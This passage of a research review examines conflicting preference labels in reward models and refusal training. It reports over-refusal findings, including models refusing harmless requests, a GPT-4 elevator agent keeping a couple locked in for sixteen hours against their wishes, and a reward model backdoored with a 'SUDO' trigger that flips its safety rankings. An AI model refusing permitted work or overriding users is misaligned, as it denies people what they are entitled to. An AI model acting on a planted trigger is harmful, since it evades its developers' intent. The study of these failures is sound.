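*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the instability to features that help predict labels in the training data but are easily disturbed by rewording. The researchers used *sparse autoencoders* to find these features. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier that used these features could tell flipped harmlessness pairs from ordinary ones with more than 90 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance on paraphrases when it used the raw activity.

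They then tried two repairs that leave the reward model unchanged. One suppresses the 200 features that rewording activates most, and the other learns a small correction to the score. On harmlessness pairs that the added sentences had flipped, the learned correction restored the right ranking 81 to 100 percent of the time. On paraphrases, it restored only 20 to 33 percent for three of the models and 65 percent for Beaver. It also reversed 2 to 15 percent of the rankings that had been right on the paraphrase test. Suppressing features worked best against the "SUDO" trigger, restoring 95 percent.

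These repairs partly worked, which supports the claim that brittle features are involved, but doesn't explain why training produced those features. The study did not vary how much the training labels conflicted, so it doesn't show whether contradictory labels made the models rely more on such features.

### Scenarios that set principles against each other

If labels conflict because the rules do, models should diverge most where the rules conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve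 IT costs. They also added versions in which the user strongly favors one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each request. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it), then placed every model's response on it. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

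The researchers then used a majority vote of three AI judges to check whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. The judges found that all five models violated it in 1.1 percent of a random sample of the scenarios, and in 5.1 percent of the scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7 percent at low levels of disagreement to 9.7 percent at the highest. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that if five quite different responses all violate a specification, the specification is probably at fault. For some requests, for example, its instruction to assume good intentions conflicts with its safety restrictions, so both answering and refusing break a rule.

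That inference seems reasonable for the cases they examined, but it explains only a small part of the divergence. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one model passed in about 90 percent of scenarios, so an acceptable response usually existed. A request may also produce both divergence and violations simply because it is hard.

Disagreement among the judges makes the figures less certain. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged problems in 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 percent and o3 in 35.5 percent. Each pair of judges agreed between 68 and 77 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42. In one case, the model refused a user's request to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into Gen Z slang and emojis. Gemini rated the refusal acceptable, as polite pushback in the user's interest. Claude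 rated it a violation, because the specification lets a model transform text that the user supplies. If a developer used both judges to label training data, that refusal would get contradictory labels even with no human rater involved.

Sometimes the specification did not settle which refusal was better. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some also suggested other means of self-defense while others only refused. The judges passed them all. MultiPref's annotators often disagreed about the same kind of choice.

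Differences between models are also only a rough proxy for instability. The five OpenAI models share a specification, so comparing them is somewhat like retraining one model several times, but they differ in size, data and training method. Stable behavior can also violate a specification. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers interpreted as a breach of the instruction to present any point of view.

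### Other causes of unstable refusals

Several other things can make refusals erratic, including safety filters that are separate from the model's training. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a synthetic biology study plan that Claude 4 Sonnet handled differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a filter that Anthropic had deployed with Opus, so changing the preference labels would not have removed that refusal.

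Refusal training can also make models refuse harmless requests even when its labels are consistent. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that models trained to refuse toxic requests became much safer, but also refused more than 20 percent of requests that only looked toxic. It attributes this to the model representing the two kinds of request in similar ways, so that training it to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other. In one small model, the chance of refusing a completely ordinary request rose to about 10 percent partway through training.

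*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless phrases that appear in harmful training requests. Words like "inject" and "drop" are routine in SQL, a database language, but may sound dangerous. Training on 248 harmless requests built around such phrases gave a better balance between safety and needless refusals than training on about 22,000 generic ones. A model that reacts to these phrases will change its decision when a user picks a synonym, so its behavior is unstable even if the labels don't contradict each other.

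Mu and colleagues note that results after reinforcement learning often vary considerably, and they averaged their evaluations over five versions of each model saved near the end of training. A researcher who compared only one version of each model could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the labels.

### What a controlled test would need

To show that contradictory labels cause instability, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in whether their labels conflict. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that inserted conflicting safety labels and measured over-refusal or flips between refusal and compliance. Researchers have trained models on randomly flipped labels, but they measured general response quality.

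The poisoned reward model comes closest to a test of conflicting labels. One in ten of its training examples taught it to reverse its preferences when "SUDO" appears, so its training data rewarded opposite rankings of the same kind of response. The trigger flipped 92.5 percent of its correct harmlessness rankings, but paraphrases and added sentences flipped its rankings less easily than those of the other three models. This fits the idea that a model can learn conflicting labels without disrupting its other decisions if a reliable cue marks the conflict. But nobody compared it with an otherwise identical unpoisoned model, and most conflicts between raters don't come with such a clear cue.

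A proper test could use 1,000 borderline requests, each with an answer, a refusal and two labels. In a consistent dataset, both labels would favor the answer on half the requests and the refusal on the other half, according to a simple rule such as one based on topic. In a conflicting dataset, every request would have one label favoring the answer and one favoring the refusal. Both datasets would contain the same number of labels favoring refusal, so the imbalance that skewed OpenAI's reward model could not explain a difference in results. Researchers would train several models on each dataset with different seeds, then test them all on paraphrases chosen in advance.

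They would also need a third dataset, in which raters agree that every request is a toss-up. One label each way adds the following to the Bradley-Terry loss, where g is the score gap:

−ln sigmoid(g) − ln sigmoid(−g)

If the developer counts a tie as half a vote for each response, two raters who both call the pair a tie add the same votes as two raters who disagree. If models trained on the ties turned out to be as unstable as models trained on the conflicting labels, the cause would be the narrow margin. Getting raters to agree would then make refusals more stable only if they agreed that one response was better.

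## Who should resolve a contradiction, and at what stage?

A developer can resolve disagreement among raters by rewriting the guideline until it supports only one answer, choosing raters who read it alike, or using a formula that gives dissenters less weight. It can also keep both labels and teach the model when each one applies. These remedies leave the decision to different people, and each hides something different. Lawyers have worked on the same problem for centuries, and their methods show what a resolution requires.

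### Law's tools for conflicting rules

A court can resolve a contradiction between two rules by applying one of three maxims, usually known by their Latin names. Under *lex superior* a higher-ranking rule prevails over a lower one, under *lex specialis* a specific rule prevails over a general one, and under *lex posterior* a later rule prevails over an earlier one. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* questions whether the last is needed. A court can also look for a reading that lets both texts stand.

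Two raters apply the same guideline to the painkiller question on the same afternoon. One prefers response A, which gives the waiting time and the daily maximum, and the other prefers response B, which refers the user to a pharmacist.

Letting the higher rule override the lower one works only if the rules are ranked. Federal law overrides conflicting state law because the U.S. Constitution ranks them, and a developer could likewise let a pharmacist's label override a crowdworker's. But these two raters have the same job and the same guideline, so neither label outranks the other. Even a clear ranking doesn't settle what the higher rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying their orders. A couple who seemed unaware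 of a lockdown during a deadly outbreak asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut them in for their own safety and was still keeping the doors closed sixteen hours later, when one of them was in tears.

The maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one requires two rules of different breadth. If one guideline covered medical questions and another covered printed doses of ordinary medicines, the one about doses would prevail and A would win. But a label has no breadth, because it records only which response won on one prompt. Written rules can also be hard to rank by breadth. A guideline on ordinary painkillers and a guideline on users with an unknown medical history both cover this question, and neither is narrower than the other. Zorzetto (2012), in *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation*, notes that lawyers regard the maxim as plain, and that most theories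 discuss only its clashes with the other two maxims.

Preferring the later label works well when a developer has changed its instructions, as with the March and September batches. The developer can delete the March labels or have raters redo them. When two labels come from the same afternoon, their order shows only which rater reached the item first, which is no reason to prefer the later one.

Reconciling the two labels would mean finding a response that respects both raters' concerns, such as one that gives the dose and names the conditions that call for a pharmacist. Interpreting the existing labels can't produce that response, so someone has to write it and ask both raters to judge it. The conflict between A and B remains in the data until someone removes it.

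The maxims can also clash. Suppose the March instruction is to refer users with liver disease to a doctor, and a broader September instruction is to give everyone the printed dose. The March instruction is more specific, but the September one is later, so a developer who already knows which answer it wants can cite whichever maxim supports it. *Después, mas alto y excepcional*, a Spanish-language article on the three maxims, observes that people often use them as ad hoc justifications.

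The hardest conflicts in alignment resemble a kind of legal conflict that the maxims handle badly. In *Kritička analiza Guastinijeva shvaćanja sukoba*, Burazin and Keršić (2024) explain that the maxims usually can't settle conflicts between constitutional rights, which most lawyers treat as principles and not as rules. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" are principles too, and a developer may well have issued them on the same day, with equal rank and breadth.

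### Rewriting the rule and instructing its interpreters

The rule writer can act before anyone labels anything. *Statutory Construction*, by researchers at Princeton University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tests two ways of getting interpreters to agree. The first is to give them all the same method of interpretation, and the second is to rewrite the rule.

In both experiments, a language model acts as judge. It reads one rule, a user's prompt and a response, and decides whether the response complies. The researchers measure disagreement among several judgments by their *entropy*:

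entropy = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judgments that find compliance. Entropy is 0 when all the judgments match and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4-to-1 split gives 0.72 and a 3-to-2 split gives 0.97.

The rules were 56 principles from an early constitution for Claude, reworded as commands. The test cases were 5,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families served as judges. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule requiring a response to recognize a right to universal equality, at least one judge dissented in 94 percent of them.

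The researchers then took the five rules with the highest entropy and told all five judges to use the same interpretive strategy. They adapted 12 strategies from *Reading Law*, a book by the U.S. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. The table gives average entropy with no strategy, with two of the tools described above, and with whichever strategy worked best for that rule.

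| The response must... | No strategy | Reconcile the parts | Specific over general | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize universal equality | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

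Average entropy across the five rules fell from 0.67 to 0.57 with reconciliation and to 0.47 with the best strategy for each rule. The 0.47 figure is optimistic because the best strategies were chosen after the results were known. The best single strategy, which was to assume that every word in a rule adds something, averaged 0.52.

Some strategies increased disagreement among the judges. Telling them not to extend a rule to anything it leaves out raised entropy on the human-control rule from 0.64 to 0.67. Narrowing the range of permitted readings can raise entropy, although the paper argues that in principle it cannot. A panel split 9 to 1 has an entropy of 0.47, and if only the dissenter and one judge from the majority remain, it rises to 1.

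In the rewriting experiment, one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each of the 12 strategies, and entropy measured how much its 12 verdicts differed. A smaller Qwen model proposed new wordings. In one version, it saw three conversations on which the judge's verdicts had differed and wrote ten candidates per round, and the researchers kept the candidate with the lowest entropy. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for low entropy and for changing few characters. The next table shows shortened versions of the best revisions and their entropy on the 5,000 test conversations.

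| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
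| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Average entropy fell by 87 percent. Seven people checked whether the meaning had changed, and a majority accepted each of these revisions but only one of the five from the method without reinforcement learning. That method had turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme."

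Some of the improvement probably comes from making the rules easier to satisfy. Three of the five revisions replace a duty with a prohibition. For example, a bread recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict judge could fail it under the original rule, but every judge should pass it under the revised one. Entropy can be low because a rule is clear or because it is empty, and it would be zero for a rule that only required a response to contain words.

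The result also depends on who counts as a reasonable interpreter. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule, but it was among the most stable when one model tried different strategies. The torture rule showed the opposite pattern. The same judge guided the revisions and scored the revised rules, so it isn't clear that five different models would agree on the revised rules any more than they did on the originals.

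These experiments are good evidence that a rule writer can reduce vagueness with little effort. They are weaker evidence about contradiction, because each judge saw only one rule at a time. The researchers also didn't train a model on the more consistent judgments. They acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended, and that lawmakers sometimes leave a rule ambiguous on purpose.

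### Leaving the decision to raters

Even a well-written guideline depends on how raters apply it, so a developer can also work on that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits when labels drift over time. For conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, it suggests policy-specific guidelines and *rule-level labels*. A rater would record whether a response states a dose and whether it mentions liver disease, instead of choosing the better response. Raters will probably agree more often on such questions, but somebody else has to decide how much each answer counts.

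The choice of raters can settle a conflict before it appears in the labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends a pool of raters that reflects the people the model will serve. It also reports that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped publishing raters' backgrounds and training. An outsider who sees high agreement therefore can't tell whether the question was easy or the raters were alike.

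A rater can also undo the rule writer's decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at disputed pairs from MultiPref in which one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused. An AI judge preferred the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Disputes over refusing came up in 21 of them, and the judge favored compliance every time. On six ambiguous prompts, at least one model asked the user for clarification, and that response lost five times. If a developer's policy is to refuse whenever some users think the model should, using such a judge to label training data would reward violations of that policy.

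### Dropping or down-weighting divided pairs

When provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, American courts can, as a last resort, give effect to neither. The equivalent for labels is to delete the pairs that annotators disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, removed 15 percent of its samples because annotators could not agree on a winner. The project had written a criterion for each comparison and had already discarded 23 percent of samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific. Careful wording evidently didn't remove all the disagreement, even among a small group of PhD students.

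Deleting a contradictory pair can change how the reward model scores the two replies. If the necklace pair stays in the data with one label each way, the labels push the score gap toward zero. If the developer deletes it, the gap depends entirely on what the model learned from other pairs. The model will then score the long reply well above the other if raters favored detailed answers elsewhere, and nothing in the data will show that raters disagreed about this pair.

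*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logical contradictions as noise and models the remaining disagreement. For example, one annotator may rate two responses good and normal, while another rates them good and bad. Both annotators prefer the same response, so this example doesn't cover the sharper disagreement in which they prefer opposite ones.

Majority voting keeps the response pair but discards the dissenting labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit is uncertain. The researchers trained reward models either on the majority's verdict or on the share of annotators who preferred each response. With MultiPref data, majority labels gave higher accuracy than shares on one benchmark (75.9 versus 71.7 percent) but lower accuracy on another (57.1 versus 59.3 percent). With HelpSteer3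 data, majority labels were slightly worse on both. When the researchers trained policies against the MultiPref reward models, the policy trained against the majority-label model soon deteriorated as it exploited errors in that model's scores.

A gentler method gives less weight to raters who seem unreliable. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 annotators while it trains the policy. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, Llama-3-8B had a win rate of 44.4 percent with this method and 39.3 percent with ordinary direct preference optimization. The gain for Mistral-7B was smaller, from 26.4 to 28.8 percent.

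Such methods can misclassify a minority as bad workers. Suppose 30 of 100 raters sincerely prefer referrals on health questions, which make up 40 percent of the data. They match the majority's verdict 10 percent of the time on those questions and 90 percent of the time on everything else, or 58 percent overall. The other 70 raters match it 90 percent of the time. The standard weight for independent raters is the log-odds of being right, which is 0.32 for the minority and 2.20 for the rest. The 30 raters then have about 6 percent of the total weight, even on questions where they were as accurate as everyone else.

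### Predicting a spread of scores

A *distributional reward model* keeps the disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a version that assumes people's scores for a response follow a bell curve, and predicts the curve's mean and spread. The difference between two responses' scores then has its own curve. A difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie, up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted share of each verdict matches the annotators' actual verdicts.

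The model flags a pair as divided when the two means are close and the spreads are large. The reported AUROC is 0.16 higher than for standard reward models, the rise from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref mentioned earlier, with almost no change in how often the model picked the response annotators preferred. Guessing would score 0.5, so about a quarter of the improvement only brings AUROC up to chance.

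An AUROC of 0.615 is too low for automatic filtering. About 11 percent of MultiPref pairs are strongly divided, or 110 in every 1,000. If the model's measure of division is normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a threshold that catches half of those 110 would also flag about 300 of the other 890. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest removing flagged pairs or handling them specially during training, but they used the method to find divisive benchmark prompts and did not train a policy with it.

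The predicted spreads are also hard to interpret. If two responses have means of 1 and 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, people prefer the better one 76 percent of the time. Doubling all four numbers leaves that percentage unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the means and spreads. They add two *anchors*, labels showing whether a single response clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84 percent of judgments put a response above the low bar and 50 percent put it above the high one, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the shares are 69 and 50 percent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

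With anchors, the MultiPref models reached between 78 and 82 percent accuracy on the benchmark where majority labels had reached 75.9 percent. But the anchor labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so part of the gain may come from those systems' existing ability to recognize good responses. Labels from one AI system are also unlikely to show how widely people differ.

The spread of a response's predicted scores doesn't determine how to handle disagreement, and the obvious way to use it disadvantages minorities. Fang and colleagues got better results by ranking responses on a low percentile of their predicted scores, which penalizes a wide spread. At the 10th percentile, a bland response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.36, while one that some people love and others hate, with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 2, scores −1.26. A model that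 represents disagreement well can still be used to avoid whatever people disagree about.

### Naming the preference in the prompt

The last stage at which a conflict can be resolved is in the model itself, by recording the missing context and including it in the input. For example, opposite labels on the necklace answers no longer contradict each other once each is tied to a user who asked for the length that label favors. Some evidence suggests that leaving out the context does harm. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught the models to rely on superficial features such as text format. Writing out the preference behind each pair helped prevent this, partly by making it possible to keep conflicting preferences separate.

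Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, train on both sides of a conflict deliberately. Their method, *preference-paired fine-tuning*, takes one scenario and two opposed preferences, such as risk-taking and caution. The model sees the scenario once with each preference named in the prompt and learns the matching answer. The loss for the pair is

loss = λ₊ · loss(answer given preference 1) + λ₋ · loss(answer given preference 2)

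where λ₊ and λ₋ set the weight on each side. Adding the two losses before updating the model keeps the order of the examples from affecting the result. Training used about 1,000 examples. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B at picking an option that fits the named preference.

| Training | Preference 1 named | Preference 2 named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 64% |
| Preference 1 only | 85% | 35% |
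| Preference 2 only | 34% | 86% |
| Both, ordinary fine-tuning | 85% | 74% |
| Both, paired fine-tuning | 88% | 82% |

Including both sides accounts for most of the benefit, and pairing adds less. On a second benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 96.67 percent with either method. Still, opposite answers to the same question did not confuse the model when the prompt specified which one applied. This design also avoids the failure that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in models that were given the criterion but had encountered it with only one type of prompt. Every scenario appears with both preferences, so the model can't infer the right answer from the scenario alone.

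The task is easier than the disputes that trouble developers. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and marked which options were risk-taking or cautious, so the model only had to recognize the right kind, not find an answer that two real people would accept. Real users also seldom state their preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore have the model infer them from three of a user's past choices, which leaves the model to decide what kind of person is asking. If it guesses wrong, the user gets an answer suited to someone with different preferences and may never know.

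Some conflicts shouldn't become a setting. The second benchmark covers hallucination, short-sightedness and sycophancy, so one side of each pair rewards a model for inventing facts, ignoring the future or flattering the user when prompted to. That may be harmless in an experiment, but a developer whose annotators disagree about a wrong algebra answer should correct the label.

### One settled rule or many preferences

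Fuller's principle favors a single settled rule, because people can't follow two that conflict. Pluralists, who want models to reflect the range of human values, reply that a developer can always get consistency by removing whoever disagrees. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* therefore recommends keeping and publishing every annotator's labels, so that others can study the disagreement and train on it.

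A settled rule such as "be brief unless the user asks for detail" can serve two groups, so the two sides conflict only when one response has to serve everyone or when the model can't tell which group a user belongs to.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't express a preference, although pluralists and the methods they criticize both assume that every label does. One annotator scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100, and a reward model personalized to that annotator would be fitting noise. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or down-weight such labels and use pluralistic methods only for genuine preferences. They also argue that a richer statistical model of noise wouldn't handle every kind of inconsistency, because different kinds need different treatment. For example, a better estimate of the noise won't repair a badly worded question.

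But their own evidence can also support the pluralists. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict changed on nearly one prompt in five. The new verdicts are an improvement if those annotators had no real opinions, but if they had unusual, sincere ones, removing them is the silencing that pluralists warn about.

A developer can help distinguish the two cases by repeating a small share of items, rewording some, and asking annotators for their reasons. The table lists a remedy for each main kind of conflict.

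| Conflict | Suitable remedy | Who decides | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and labels with no preference behind them | Repeat items, then drop or down-weight | Aggregation method | A sincere minority, if the test is agreement with others |
| A vague guideline | Rewrite it and test it on real cases | Rule writer | A change in what the rule requires |
| Old and new instructions | Keep the later, relabel the rest | Rule writer | Good reasons for the old instruction |
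| Helpfulness against harmlessness | Record the criterion and label some items by both | Rule writer and raters | How much each criterion should count |
| Different tastes that users can state | Name the preference in the prompt, or ask | Model | Wrong guesses about the user |
| Different values, one answer for all | Publish a rule and keep the dissenting labels | Rule writer | Nothing, if the developer reports who lost |
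| A cycle | Choose a voting rule openly | Aggregation method | The majorities that lose |

Most of these remedies depend on records that a developer has to keep from the start, such as who gave each label, when, and under which instructions. If the developer records only which response won, nobody can tell later whether the losing one got no votes or nearly half of them.
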